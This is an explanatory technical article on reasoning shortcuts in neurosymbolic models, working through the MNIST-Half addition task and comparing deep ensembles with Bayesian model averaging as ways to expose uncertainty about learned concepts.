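# Deep ensembles and Bayesian model averaging for uncertainty about reasoning shortcuts in neurosymbolic models

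## What is a reasoning shortcut, and why does one accurate model not reveal it?

Neurosymbolic artificial intelligence combines neural networks, which learn from data, with explicit rules such as traffic law or arithmetic. In one common design, a neural network turns an input such as a photograph into named concepts ("red light", "the digit 3"), and fixed rules then derive a label from those concepts. This lets people inspect the concepts behind any decision. During training, however, the model usually receives only the correct labels, not the correct concepts, so it can learn to reach the right label from the wrong concepts. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. A single model can get every label right and still assign high confidence to the wrong concepts. One way to find out which concepts are in doubt is to train several models and average their predictions, as deep ensembles and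 Bayesian model averaging do.

### From an image to a label

A neurosymbolic predictor has two parts, a concept extractor and knowledge. The concept extractor is a neural network that maps an input to a probability distribution over concepts. The knowledge is a fixed set of rules that maps concepts to a label. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of reasoning shortcuts, gives a simplified driving example. The input is a dashcam image, the concepts include "red light" and "pedestrian", and the label is stop or go. The rule is that a pedestrian or a red light means stop.

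Suppose that for some image the extractor gives "red light" a probability of 0.9 and "pedestrian" a probability of 0.2. The predictor adds up the probabilities of all the concept combinations that lead to each label. If the two concepts are independent given the image (a common assumption, with costs of its own), the combination "neither" has probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. Go therefore gets 0.08 and stop gets 0.92. In general,

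P(y | x) = Σ_c P(c | x) · 1[β(c) = y]

Here x is the input and y is a label. The sum runs over all concept vectors c, each of which lists one value for every concept. The knowledge assigns the label β(c) to c, and the bracket equals 1 when that label is y and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the network to raise the logarithm of this probability for the correct labels, with no supervision on the concepts.

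DeepProbLog, a programming language that joins neural networks to probabilistic logic, computes its labels with this sum. The Semantic Loss instead adds a penalty to the training objective when predictions break the rules, and Logic Tensor Networks replace true and false with degrees of truth. When the extractor assigns probability 1 to one value of each concept, these designs all apply the rules in the same way, and Marconato and colleagues conclude that they then all admit the same shortcuts.

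A network might output "red light" for every pedestrian and "pedestrian" for every red light. It would still label every image correctly, because either concept leads to stop. More data would not expose the error, since the network would score as well as a correct one even if the training set held every combination of lights and pedestrians. The error becomes harmful when someone reuses the concepts under other rules. In the survey's example, engineers move the extractor to an ambulance, which may cross a red light in an emergency. The ambulance fails to stop for a pedestrian because the extractor outputs "red light" instead.

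### Solutions and shortcuts

Write g for the true concept vector of an input. A concept map α sends each true vector g to the vector that the model predicts. The map is a solution if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g that occurs in the training data.

The condition requires the rules to give the same label for the predicted concepts as for the true ones, but only for concept vectors in the training data. The identity map, α(g) = g, is the intended solution, and every other solution is a reasoning shortcut. This includes a map that is correct on every training vector but wrong on some unseen combination of concepts.

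The definition usually comes with two assumptions. The first is that the input determines its concepts, so each image has exactly one true g. A pedestrian hidden behind a van would violate this assumption. The second is that the concepts determine the label, so β(g) is a single value. This would fail if two drivers facing the same lights and pedestrians could rightly act differently. Both assumptions hold in the simplified driving task and in the digit tasks below.

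The driving rule allows many shortcuts. Two yes-or-no concepts give four concept vectors, and so 4⁴ = 256 possible maps from these vectors to themselves. The vector "no red light, no pedestrian" must map to itself, because no other vector gives the label "go". Each of the other three can map to any of those three without changing the label. That makes 3³ = 27 solutions, of which 26 are shortcuts. Besides the swap, they include maps that merge the two concepts and call both "red light".

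The number of shortcuts falls when the extractor cannot produce every map. If an input consists of separate objects, such as two handwritten digits side by side, engineers often run the same network on each object in turn. This shared extractor cannot swap the two objects or read a digit differently depending on the digit beside it. In an example from Marconato and colleagues, the label for two bits is 1 when the bits differ. An unrestricted extractor has 15 shortcuts in this case, while a shared extractor has only one, which reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0. Dashcam images are harder to separate into objects because another system must first locate the objects, and it may make mistakes.

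### MNIST-Half, a task with three solutions

*BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of Their Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2024) uses MNIST-Half, a small addition task built from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The task is simple enough to solve by hand. Each input is a pair of digit images, the concepts are the two digits (0 to 4), and the label is their sum. The training data contain only four sums: 0+0, 0+1, 2+3 and 2+4. The same network predicts both digits.

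Let d₀ be the value that the network outputs for an image of a 0, d₁ the value for an image of a 1, and so on. Correct labels on the training data require

- d₀ + d₀ = 0
- d₀ + d₁ = 1
- d₂ + d₃ = 5
- d₂ + d₄ = 6

The first equation gives d₀ = 0, and the second then gives d₁ = 1. The other two give d₃ = 5 − d₂ and d₄ = 6 − d₂. Since no value may exceed 4, d₂ can only be 2, 3 or 4, so there are three solutions.

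| Values for images of 2, 3 and 4 | 2+3 (in training) | 2+4 (in training) | 3+4 (not in training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4 (intended) | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 3, 2, 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| 4, 1, 2 | 5 | 6 | 3 |

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, list the same three and observe that each shortcut gives two different digits the same value. In the second row, images of 2 and 4 are both read as 3. In the third, images of 1 and 3 are both read as 1. Requiring every digit to have a different value would therefore leave only the intended reading.

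The BEARS paper is inconsistent about which digits are safe from shortcuts. The main text lists only the 0, but the appendix lists both the 0 and the 1. The equations and the paper's own measurements support the appendix. When Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on MNIST-Half, it got 98% of the sums right but only 43% of the digits, and it got 6% of the sums right on pairs absent from training. If the data contain each pair in both orders and equally often, 6 of every 14 digits (43%) are a 0 or a 1. Both shortcuts read these correctly and misread every 2, 3 and 4. Of the 18 ordered pairs outside the training data, both shortcuts get only 1+1 right, which is about 6%. If the model had also misread the 1, it would have recognized only 29% of the digits.

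### Why accurate and confident labels give no warning

All three solutions produce the correct sum for every training pair and for any new images of the same pairs. Training maximizes likelihood, which is identical for all three. The usual held-out test set cannot distinguish them either, because it contains the same four sums.

A model's confidence in its label does not reveal a reasoning shortcut. A network that is certain that a 2 and a 3 are a 4 and a 1 gives the sum 5 a probability of 1, just as a correct network does. The network is also unlikely to be uncertain about the digits themselves, because in practice single models tend to be highly confident in concepts they have learned wrongly.

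A reasoning shortcut is harmless if the model is only needed for the sums of these pairs, but it becomes a problem when the data or the rules change, or when people rely on the concepts directly. The last column of the table shows what happens when the data change. Three models that agreed on every training example give three different answers to 3+4. The ambulance example shows a change of rules. Even if nothing changes, explanations can be wrong, since the explanation for a car stopping for a pedestrian will be a red light. The survey adds the case of formal verification, where engineers try to prove a property such as "the car always stops for pedestrians". If the proof takes its definition of "pedestrian" from a faulty extractor, it doesn't show that the car stops for actual pedestrians.

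### Measuring confidence in concepts

Later comparisons between models depend on two measures, entropy and expected calibration error. Entropy describes how widely a model spreads its probability:

H = −Σ_c P(c | x) · log P(c | x)

Entropy is zero when the model assigns all probability to one concept vector and largest when it treats all concept vectors as equally likely. Given an image of a 2, a network that outputs "3" with certainty has entropy 0. A network that gives 2, 3 and 4 a probability of one third each has entropy log 3, or about 1.10 with natural logarithms. Computing entropy doesn't require knowing the true digit.

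Expected calibration error (ECE) does require the true concepts. It compares how confident a model is with how often it is right. The evaluator sorts n predictions into bins by their confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin b by the number of predictions n_b in it:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

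If half of a model's predictions have a confidence of 0.95 and 60% of them are right, while the other half have a confidence of 0.55 and 50% are right, the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.35 and 0.05. The ECE is their average, 0.20. It can be computed for labels or for concepts, and with reasoning shortcuts the two values can differ greatly. A model with perfect labels and confident, wrong concepts has a label ECE near zero and a high concept ECE.

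### Four causes, and the price of concept labels

According to the survey, whether a task has shortcuts depends on the knowledge, the training data, the training objective and the architecture of the extractor. MNIST-Half is small enough to show the effect of each.

- Knowledge: if the label gave the product of the two digits as well as their sum, only the intended reading would survive.
- Data: adding the pair 2+2 would have the same effect, because d₂ + d₂ = 4 forces d₂ = 2.
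- Objective: a term that rewards the model for redrawing each image from its predicted digit would count against both shortcuts, since no single drawing fits two different digits.
- Architecture: the shared extractor has already done most of the work. A network that took in each pair as a whole could read the four training pairs in 1 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 24 ways and still get every sum right.

These remedies do not work for every task. No one can add rules to arithmetic at will, and reconstructing a street scene from a handful of concepts is hardly practical. Reconstruction also does not prevent a shortcut that swaps concepts one for one, because each concept still has its own value.

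The direct remedy is to label the concepts and penalize the extractor when it gets them wrong. In MNIST-Half, labeling one digit can be enough. The three solutions disagree about the 2, the 3 and the 4, so the true value of any one of these digits settles the other two. Real tasks need more labels. BDD-OIA, the dashcam dataset behind the driving example, has 21 yes-or-no concepts. Takemura and colleagues analyzed a much reduced version of it, with constraints from a few synthetic examples, and their repair procedure still had to fix the meaning of all 21 concepts to remove every shortcut.

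Even that may understate how much labeling is needed. A flexible extractor can fit the labeled combinations of concepts and still misread the others, so in the worst case annotators have to label every combination, which for 21 yes-or-no concepts means about two million. Large pretrained models could supply the labels at lower cost, but Marconato and colleagues caution that such models can get even basic concepts wrong, and the extractor would then learn their errors.

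This expense led Marconato and colleagues, in the BEARS paper, to a more modest goal, which they call shortcut awareness. They leave the shortcuts in place and ask that the model's confidence show where they are. Their definition has three requirements:

- The model should be accurate and confident on concepts that no shortcut affects, and have low confidence on the rest.
- Its labels should stay accurate.
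- It should not depend on expensive supervision such as concept labels.

In MNIST-Half, an aware model would classify every 0 and 1 with high confidence. For images of a 2, 3 or 4, it would divide its probability among the values in the table, and it would still add the training pairs correctly. To get these sums right, it must interpret the two images in a pair jointly, reading a 2 as a 3 only when it reads the 3 beside it as a 2.

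Awareness is a weaker goal than correctness. An aware model is no better at recognizing a 2 than an unaware one, but its user can see that it is uncertain and can decide not to rely on the answer, or to get a label. Ordinary training does not favor awareness, because a model that divides its probability among all three solutions has exactly the same likelihood as one that puts all its probability on a single wrong solution. In practice, a single training run tends to settle on one solution.

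## What do deep ensembles and Bayesian model averaging compute, and are they the same thing?

Bayesian model averaging combines the predictions from every possible setting of a network's parameters, weighting each by its probability given the data, whereas a deep ensemble averages the predictions of a few trained networks equally. When a task has reasoning shortcuts, the weight given to each model determines how uncertain the averaged prediction is about the concepts.

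### Averaging over all possible networks

The parameters θ of a network are the numbers that training adjusts. Given training data D, Bayesian model averaging predicts the label y of an input x as

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

Here p(y | x, θ) is the prediction of the network with parameters θ. The integral runs over all parameter settings, and each prediction counts in proportion to the posterior p(θ | D), which is the probability of that setting in light of the data. Bayes' rule builds the posterior from two parts:

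p(θ | D) ∝ p(D | θ) · p(θ)

The prior p(θ) is the probability of the setting before seeing any data. Researchers usually choose a simple prior, such as a bell curve centered at zero for each parameter. The likelihood p(D | θ) is the probability that the network assigns to all the correct training labels together.

In a neurosymbolic predictor, the same formula can average concepts, with p(c | x, θ) in place of p(y | x, θ). Applying the rules to the averaged concepts gives the same result as averaging the labels, provided the average is taken over whole concept vectors. For example, the three solutions of the MNIST-Half addition task read the pair 2+3 as (2, 3), (3, 2) and (4, 1), so an equal average gives the sum 5 a probability of 1. Averaging each digit separately and then combining the results lowers that probability to one third, because only three of the nine combinations add up to 5.

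Researchers can compute the integral exactly only for the simplest networks, so practical methods average the predictions of a limited number of parameter settings. The most faithful methods, such as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, draw samples that come ever closer to the true posterior. However, the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) notes that these methods need a lot of computation and are sensitive to how they are configured. Most researchers therefore use methods that need less computation.

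### Deep ensembles, MC dropout and the Laplace approximation

Deep ensembles became popular through Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. The procedure has three steps:

1. Create M networks with the same architecture and give each its own random starting parameters.
2. Train each network separately on the full training set, in its own random order, usually by maximizing the likelihood.
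3. Average the predicted probabilities, with a weight of 1/M for each network.

The original method also had an optional step, training on slightly perturbed inputs, which many later users leave out. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tried giving each network a different random resample of the data, but this made the results worse, probably because each network then trained on only about 63% of the distinct examples. The members of a standard ensemble therefore differ only in their random initializations and the order of their data. The procedure does not encourage them to disagree, and if every run learns the same shortcut, the average is as overconfident as a single model.

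Monte Carlo (MC) dropout and the Laplace approximation need only one training run. MC dropout switches off a random set of the network's neurons, makes a prediction, repeats this many times with different sets, and averages the results. The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a bell curve centered on the trained parameters. The curvature of the loss at that point sets the bell curve's width, so the curve is narrow in directions where the loss rises steeply. The method then samples parameters from the curve and averages their predictions.

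The Laplace approximation and MC dropout both mostly explore the neighborhood of one trained network. The loss of a neural network resembles a landscape with many valleys, and training moves downhill into one of them. The starting points that lead to the same low point form its basin. The Laplace approximation describes the surroundings of a single low point. MC dropout derives every variant from the same parent network, so it may cover only one peak of the posterior, as *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) points out. Separate training runs start in different places and can end in different basins.

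Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, tested how much this matters on a small regression problem. They used 200 runs of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to compute the Bayesian average almost exactly, and an ensemble of 50 networks came close to it. Variational inference fits a simple distribution to the posterior, and here that distribution stayed within one basin. Its predictions were far too confident in the gaps between clusters of data, and drawing more samples barely helped. But in a similar comparison, D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, found that standard ensembles also showed too little uncertainty between the data.

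*How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) studies networks that imitate Bayesian prediction on tabular data. Deep ensembles had better predictive scores than their average member at every model size, inside and outside the range of data used in pretraining. Variational samples from around a single network helped only inside that range, regardless of how many were used.

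In MNIST-Half, a method that stays near one solution is unlikely to find the others, because every path from the intended solution to a shortcut crosses networks that fit the training data much worse. Suppose a network classifies each digit image separately, and its parameters change gradually until it classifies a 2 as a 3. At some point it must give "2" a probability of exactly one half. The highest probability it can then give to the correct sum of 2+3 is also one half, however it classifies the image of the 3.

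### The dispute over whether deep ensembles are Bayesian

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented deep ensembles as a non-Bayesian alternative. Wilson and Izmailov instead called them a compelling way to approximate the Bayesian average. They argued that the aim is to estimate the integral behind that average accurately, which does not require faithful samples from the posterior. A second network that computes nearly the same function as the first adds almost nothing to the estimate, even if its posterior probability is high. A few networks from different basins can therefore approximate the average better than many samples from one basin.

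D'Angelo and Fortuin replied that finding several good networks does not guarantee the right distribution over them. Nothing stops two members of a plain ensemble from reaching the same optimum, and two networks with very different parameters may still compute the same function. They proposed adding a repulsive term to the training step:

θ_i ← θ_i + ε · [ ∇ log p(θ_i | D) − Σ_j ∇k(θ_i, θ_j) / Σ_j k(θ_i, θ_j) ]

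Here ε is the step size, k is a function that is large when two members have similar parameters, and both gradients are taken with respect to θ_i. The first term moves member i toward higher posterior probability, and the second pushes it away from the other members. D'Angelo and Fortuin showed that with this term, the members' distribution approaches the true posterior as the number of members goes to infinity, which is not guaranteed for plain ensembles. A second version of the method compares the members' outputs instead of their parameters, because different parameters can compute the same function.

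Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, identified the objective that each method minimizes. Write Q for a distribution over parameters, ℓ(θ) for the training loss and P for the prior. The general objective is

L(Q) = ∫ ℓ(θ) dQ(θ) + λ · KL(Q, P)

The KL divergence measures how far Q is from the prior. If ℓ is the negative log-likelihood and λ = 1, the distribution that minimizes L is the Bayesian posterior. A plain ensemble corresponds to λ = 0, so the prior has no effect. Shortcuts create equally good solutions, which can then appear in any proportion without changing the objective.

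Wild and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions, that random starts set the proportions in a plain ensemble, because the probability that a run ends at a given low point equals the probability that it starts in that point's basin. They concluded that a deep ensemble is "not a Bayesian procedure in any commonly accepted sense of the word". Yet when they compared plain ensembles with two theoretically sounder versions on eight regression datasets, no method was consistently best. They attribute this to the small number of members. In a toy problem with 2,000 low points and 20 members, 16 members ended up alone in their basins, and all three methods put the members in nearly the same places.

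*Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang, 2025) offers a more recent defense. Empirical Bayes methods learn the prior from the data instead of fixing it in advance. If the prior can take any form, any best-fitting prior puts all its probability on networks with the highest possible likelihood. An ensemble whose members all reach that maximum is one such prior. Because its members fit the data equally well, Bayes' rule leaves their weights unchanged. The posterior is therefore the same as the prior, and averaging the members' predictions gives the exact Bayesian model average under that prior.

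The proof is sound, but it gives little support for the particular weights in an ensemble. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many priors are equally good by this standard and that their theorem offers no way to choose among them. They also note that such priors could be said to make Bayesian inference trivial. Their result doesn't contradict that of Wild and colleagues, who assumed a fixed prior.

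Researchers disagree about whether to call deep ensembles Bayesian. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* groups them with Bayesian model averages, while *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) says deep ensembles are "hardly accepted as a Bayesian method". Gillis and Trappenberg separate deep ensembles from methods that sample a posterior, but also call them the gold standard for uncertainty.

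There is less disagreement about the mathematics. Under a prior fixed in advance, a plain ensemble does not converge to the posterior, no matter how many members it has. It can still predict very well. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), a study of ensembles for forecasting El Niño, points to one guarantee that doesn't depend on the dispute. Under standard losses, the loss of the averaged prediction is never higher than the average loss of the members.

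For shortcuts, the most important assumption is that the networks are weighted equally. *Bayesian Deep Learning for Discrete Choice* (2025) notes that this amounts to assuming every network in the ensemble has the same posterior probability.

### Doubt about which model is true

The dispute is also about the purpose of averaging. In *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, Minka (2002) responded to experiments in which Bayesian averaging had performed worse than other ways of combining models. Minka argued that it was never meant to combine models. Bayesian averaging assumes that exactly one of the candidate models generated all the data, and the weights represent uncertainty about which one. As data accumulate, the weight moves to a single model.

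Minka's example has three overlapping circles. A point belongs to a class if it lies inside at least two of them, and each candidate model uses just one circle. An equal vote among the three models is always right. Bayesian averaging concentrates its weight on the model whose circle fits slightly better than the others, and its accuracy falls as the data grow. Minka notes that this would happen even if two models had error rates of 20% and 19.99%.

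Lakshminarayanan and colleagues cited this distinction and classed deep ensembles as model combination. Wilson and Izmailov objected that the members share an architecture and that each is a complete explanation of the data. As the data rule out more explanations, the members converge on the same one, as in Bayesian averaging.

Reasoning shortcuts fit Minka's description of Bayesian model averaging well, because only one reading of the digits is right. Voting does not help here, since the three solutions of MNIST-Half give three different answers for an image of a 2. Averaging is useful because it shows the uncertainty about which answer is right.

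This differs from the usual benefit of ensembles. According to Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues, Abe and others found that ensembles give better uncertainty estimates mainly because they are more accurate, and that a single larger network of the same accuracy gives equally good estimates. Shortcuts don't reduce label accuracy, so only differences between the members' concepts can reveal them.

### Prior weights or even weights?

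Minka's weights eventually settle on one model because the models fit the data differently. Solutions to a neurosymbolic task all fit equally well. For two solutions α and α′, Bayes' rule gives

p(α | D) / p(α′ | D) = [p(D | α) / p(D | α′)] · [p(α) / p(α′)]

The prior weight p(α) is the total prior probability of the parameter settings that produce the concept map α. If both solutions give every training label a probability of 1, the first ratio on the right is 1, and the posterior odds equal the prior odds. More examples of the same kind would not change them. Bayesian averaging rules out the maps that get labels wrong and leaves the relative weights of the rest unchanged.

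Gillis and Trappenberg use the standard term epistemic uncertainty for doubt about the model, and write that it vanishes in the limit of infinite data. When shortcuts are possible, this happens only if the data include examples that rule out the shortcuts, such as labeled examples of 3+4 in MNIST-Half.

Real networks rarely fit the data equally well, and small differences add up. MNIST-Half has 2,940 training examples, so if one solution had a log-likelihood just 0.001 higher per example, its odds would be multiplied by about 19. That change would reflect how easily the network can represent each reading, which is little evidence of which reading is right.

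Suppose that the prior gives the three solutions weights of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. Since the solutions all disagree about images of a 2, 3 or 4, these weights are also the probabilities of the three possible values for such an image. The entropy of the average is

−0.90 · log 0.90 − 2 · 0.05 · log 0.05 ≈ 0.39

in nats, the unit of entropy under natural logarithms, compared with 1.10 for equal weights. The exact Bayesian average can therefore be quite confident about a digit that the training data leave completely open.

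This exposes a gap in an argument from the BEARS paper. Marconato and colleagues compare their method, which trains members to disagree about concepts, to Bayesian inference under two conditions: the prior gives some probability to every shortcut, and the likelihood rules out all models that do not fit the data. They conclude that the posterior then covers only models that meet their requirements for accuracy and calibration. The conditions do guarantee accurate labels, but they don't guarantee low confidence, which also requires the weights to be spread out. For example, the weights 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 satisfy both conditions and still give a confident average.

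We can compare the two targets by their log loss when they are wrong. The log loss is −log of the probability that the average gives to the true digit.

| Weights on the three solutions | Entropy | Log loss if the first solution is right | Log loss if another is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 (a single confident model) | 0 | 0 | infinite |
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 3.00 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

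Equal weights have the smallest worst-case loss. The unequal weights do better on average only if the favored solution is right more than about 66% of the time, so the choice depends on whether there is good reason to trust the prior.

A standard prior, such as a Gaussian over network parameters, usually contains no information about what a handwritten 2 means. Training can't be relied on to find the intended reading of the digits either. Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on MNIST-Half five times and got an average concept accuracy of 43%, which is the figure for a shortcut. If even one run had found the intended reading, the average would have been about 54%. A plain ensemble weights each reading by how often training finds it, so it could put nearly all its weight on wrong readings.

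However, a prior can contain real knowledge. Anyone who knows that different digits have different values can give both shortcuts zero weight, which leaves full confidence in the correct reading. Spreading the weight evenly would discard that knowledge.

Equal weights on the solutions can give a different result from equal weights on the concept values. Suppose two of three solutions give an image the same value and the third gives it another. Equal weights on the solutions would then give the shared value a probability of two thirds, for an entropy of 0.64. Equal weights on the two values would give an entropy of 0.69. Marconato and colleagues chose to maximize entropy over the concepts, which in this case favors equal weights on the values.

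For a warning system, spreading weight evenly over the solutions is the better default, because standard priors give no reason to prefer one solution over another and misplaced confidence can do serious harm. This is a choice about the prior and does not follow from Bayes' rule. People who know something about the concepts should first build that knowledge into the rules or the prior, then spread the weight only over the solutions that remain.

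### Separating disagreement from the members' own uncertainty

High entropy in an average has two possible sources: the members may disagree, or each may be uncertain by itself. A short derivation separates them. Let p_i(c) be the concept distribution of member i for some input, let w_i be its weight, and let p̄(c) = Σ_i w_i p_i(c) be the average. The entropy of the average is

H(p̄) = −Σ_c p̄(c) log p̄(c) = −Σ_i w_i Σ_c p_i(c) log p̄(c)

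The second step replaces the first p̄(c) with its definition. Now write log p̄(c) as log p_i(c) − log [p_i(c) / p̄(c)]. This gives

H(p̄) = Σ_i w_i H(p_i) + Σ_i w_i KL(p_i ‖ p̄)

where KL(p_i ‖ p̄) = Σ_c p_i(c) log [p_i(c) / p̄(c)] is the KL divergence of member i from the average. The entropy of the average is thus the members' average entropy plus their average divergence from the average. The second part measures disagreement, and it is zero only when all members with a positive weight give the same distribution.

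The total entropy of an ensemble's average prediction doesn't show how much its members disagree. In one ensemble of two members, one is certain that an image shows a 2 and the other is certain that it shows a 3. In another, both members give 2 and 3 a probability of one half each, perhaps because the image is blurred. Both ensembles have the same average prediction, half 2 and half 3, with an entropy of 0.69. That entropy comes entirely from disagreement between members in the first ensemble and entirely from each member's own uncertainty in the second.

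In MNIST-Half, three members that each assign probability 1 to a different one of the three solutions have zero entropy. With equal weights, each member's divergence from the average is log 3, so disagreement accounts for all 1.10 of the average's entropy. With weights of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, the divergences are 0.11, 3.00 and 3.00, and their weighted average is the 0.39 found above.

A low disagreement score does not rule out a shortcut. The members may all have learned the same one, or each member may spread its probability over several solutions, so that the uncertainty appears in the first term of the sum.

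## How do several trained models expose alternative interpretations of the same concepts?

Training can settle on any solution, so several trained models may interpret the same image in different ways. Averaging them spreads probability over the interpretations they found. This works because any model that predicts labels perfectly, whether a single network or an ensemble, predicts concepts as a weighted average of solutions would.

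### Every model with perfect labels is a mixture of solutions

Let p(c | g) be the probability that a model predicts the concept vector c, averaged over all inputs whose true concept vector is g. In the BEARS paper, Marconato and colleagues prove that every such model has a set of weights ω_α, none negative and adding up to 1, for which

p(c | g) = Σ_α ω_α · 1[α(g) = c]

The sum runs over all concept maps α. If the model gives every correct training label a probability of 1, the input determines its concepts, and the concepts determine the label, then only solutions can have a positive weight. The lemma builds on a 2023 paper by some of the same researchers.

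The proof has two steps. For the first, one choice of weights that always works is

ω_α = Π_g p(α(g) | g)

This amounts to drawing a prediction independently at random for each true vector g. Together, the draws form a map that sends g to c with probability p(c | g), as the lemma requires.

For the second step, suppose a map with positive weight is not a solution. It then maps some g in the training data to a vector with the wrong label. The model gives that vector probability at least ω_α, so the correct label has probability below 1, which contradicts the assumption of perfect labels.

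"Perfect" here means giving the correct label a probability of 1, which is stricter than perfect accuracy. A model that gives each correct label a probability of 0.9 always predicts correctly, but for any given g, a tenth of its weight is on maps that get the label wrong.

The lemma can fail when the concepts do not determine the label. Suppose the rules give "stop" for concept A, "go" for concept B, and either label with equal probability for concept C. A model that maps every C to A or B with equal probability predicts the labels as well as possible. Always mapping C to A, or always to B, would fit the data worse, so this model is not a mixture of solutions.

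Ensembles with different members can also produce the same averaged prediction. Suppose each image shows either a red light or a pedestrian. One ensemble combines a correct model with a model that swaps the two concepts. Another combines a model that always predicts "red light" with a model that always predicts "pedestrian". Both ensembles assign each concept a probability of one half on every image. The average shows which concepts are in doubt, but identifying the shortcuts each member learned requires comparing the members directly.

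### Confusion sets and the most uncertain mixture

The confusion set of a true concept vector g contains every prediction that some solution makes for it:

E(g) = { α(g) : α is a solution }

The confusion set of g always includes g, because the identity is a solution. In the driving task, the confusion set of "no red light, no pedestrian" contains only that vector, while the confusion sets of the other three vectors contain three vectors each. A confusion set can be smaller than the set of vectors with the same label. In MNIST-Half, four pairs of digits add up to 5, but the confusion set of (2, 3) contains only the three that belong to a solution: (2, 3), (3, 2) and (4, 1).

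For a mixture of solutions, let λ_c be the total weight of the solutions that send g to c. The entropy of the prediction for g is then

H = −Σ_c λ_c · log λ_c ≤ log |E(g)|

The two sides are equal when every vector in the confusion set has the same total weight. Marconato and colleagues draw two conclusions:

- If all solutions agree on g, every mixture of solutions has zero entropy for g.
- If the solutions disagree on g, at least one weighting reaches the maximum, log |E(g)|. One way is to choose one solution for each vector in the confusion set and weight them equally.

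Mixing solutions therefore never creates doubt about an unambiguous concept.

*A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) sets an equal split over the confusion set as the target. A single mixture cannot always reach this target for every concept vector g, because raising the entropy for one vector may lower it for another, as the BEARS appendix notes. A small example shows how this happens.

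Suppose a network classifies each of two digit images as 0, 1 or 2, using the same extractor for both. The label is whether the first digit is smaller than the second, and the training data contain all pairs of 0s and 1s. The network fits these labels if it maps every 0 to one number and every 1 to a larger one, so it can map 0 and 1 to (0, 1), (0, 2) or (1, 2).

With equal weights on these three readings, the pair (0, 1) has its maximum entropy of log 3, or 1.10. The pair (0, 0) then has an entropy of 0.64, below its maximum of 0.69, because two of the readings give the 0 the same value. The pair (0, 0) reaches its maximum only if the reading (1, 2) has a weight of one half, which limits the entropy for the pair (0, 1) to 1.04.

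The conflict arises because the shared extractor has to interpret a 0 the same way in every pair. An unrestricted extractor can interpret each concept vector independently, so weighting all its solutions equally gives an equal split for every vector. When there is a conflict, the BEARS paper's goal is to maximize the average entropy, which gives more influence to concept vectors that occur more often.

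### Averaging the three solutions of MNIST-Half

MNIST-Half has no such conflict. The table shows the value each solution assigns to each digit, and the two shortcuts are named after the values they assign to 2, 3 and 4.

| Image | Intended solution | Shortcut 3-2-3 | Shortcut 4-1-2 | Equal average | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 with certainty | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 with certainty | 0 |
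| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2, 3 or 4, one third each | 1.10 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1, 2 or 3, one third each | 1.10 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2, 3 or 4, one third each | 1.10 |

The average is certain about the two digits that the training data determine and maximally uncertain about the other three. It can also distinguish images that a single model labels identically. Shortcut 4-1-2 outputs "1" with certainty whether the image shows a 1 or a 3. The average gives "1" a probability of 1 when the image shows a 1, but only one third when it shows a 3.

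The ensemble can reveal the ambiguity even if none of its members is correct. If it contained only the two shortcuts, it would misclassify every 2, 3 and 4, but its members would still disagree about all three digits.

The three solutions also disagree about the labels of new pairs. For every pair missing from the training data except 1+1, they give three different sums, so averaging them with equal weights gives each sum a probability of one third.

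### Why the average must keep concepts together

Many concept extractors predict each digit independently. An ensemble of M such networks can combine its predictions for a pair in two ways. It can multiply the digit probabilities within each member and then average the results:

(1/M) Σ_i p_i(c₁ | x) · p_i(c₂ | x)

Or it can average each digit over the members first and then multiply:

[(1/M) Σ_i p_i(c₁ | x)] · [(1/M) Σ_i p_i(c₂ | x)]

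Only the first formula preserves which readings belong together. The next table gives the sum for every combination of readings of the pair (2, 3).

| | 3 read as 1 | 3 read as 2 | 3 read as 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 read as 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 read as 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 read as 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

The first formula gives one third to each of the three cells that contain a 5, because those are the readings of actual members. The second gives one ninth to every cell, so the correct sum has a probability of only one third. That sum is still the most likely, so accuracy does not suffer here, but the model is far too uncertain about a label that every member gets right. The second formula also overstates the uncertainty about the concepts, giving the pair an entropy of 2.20, twice the correct 1.10, because it treats one ambiguity as two independent ones.

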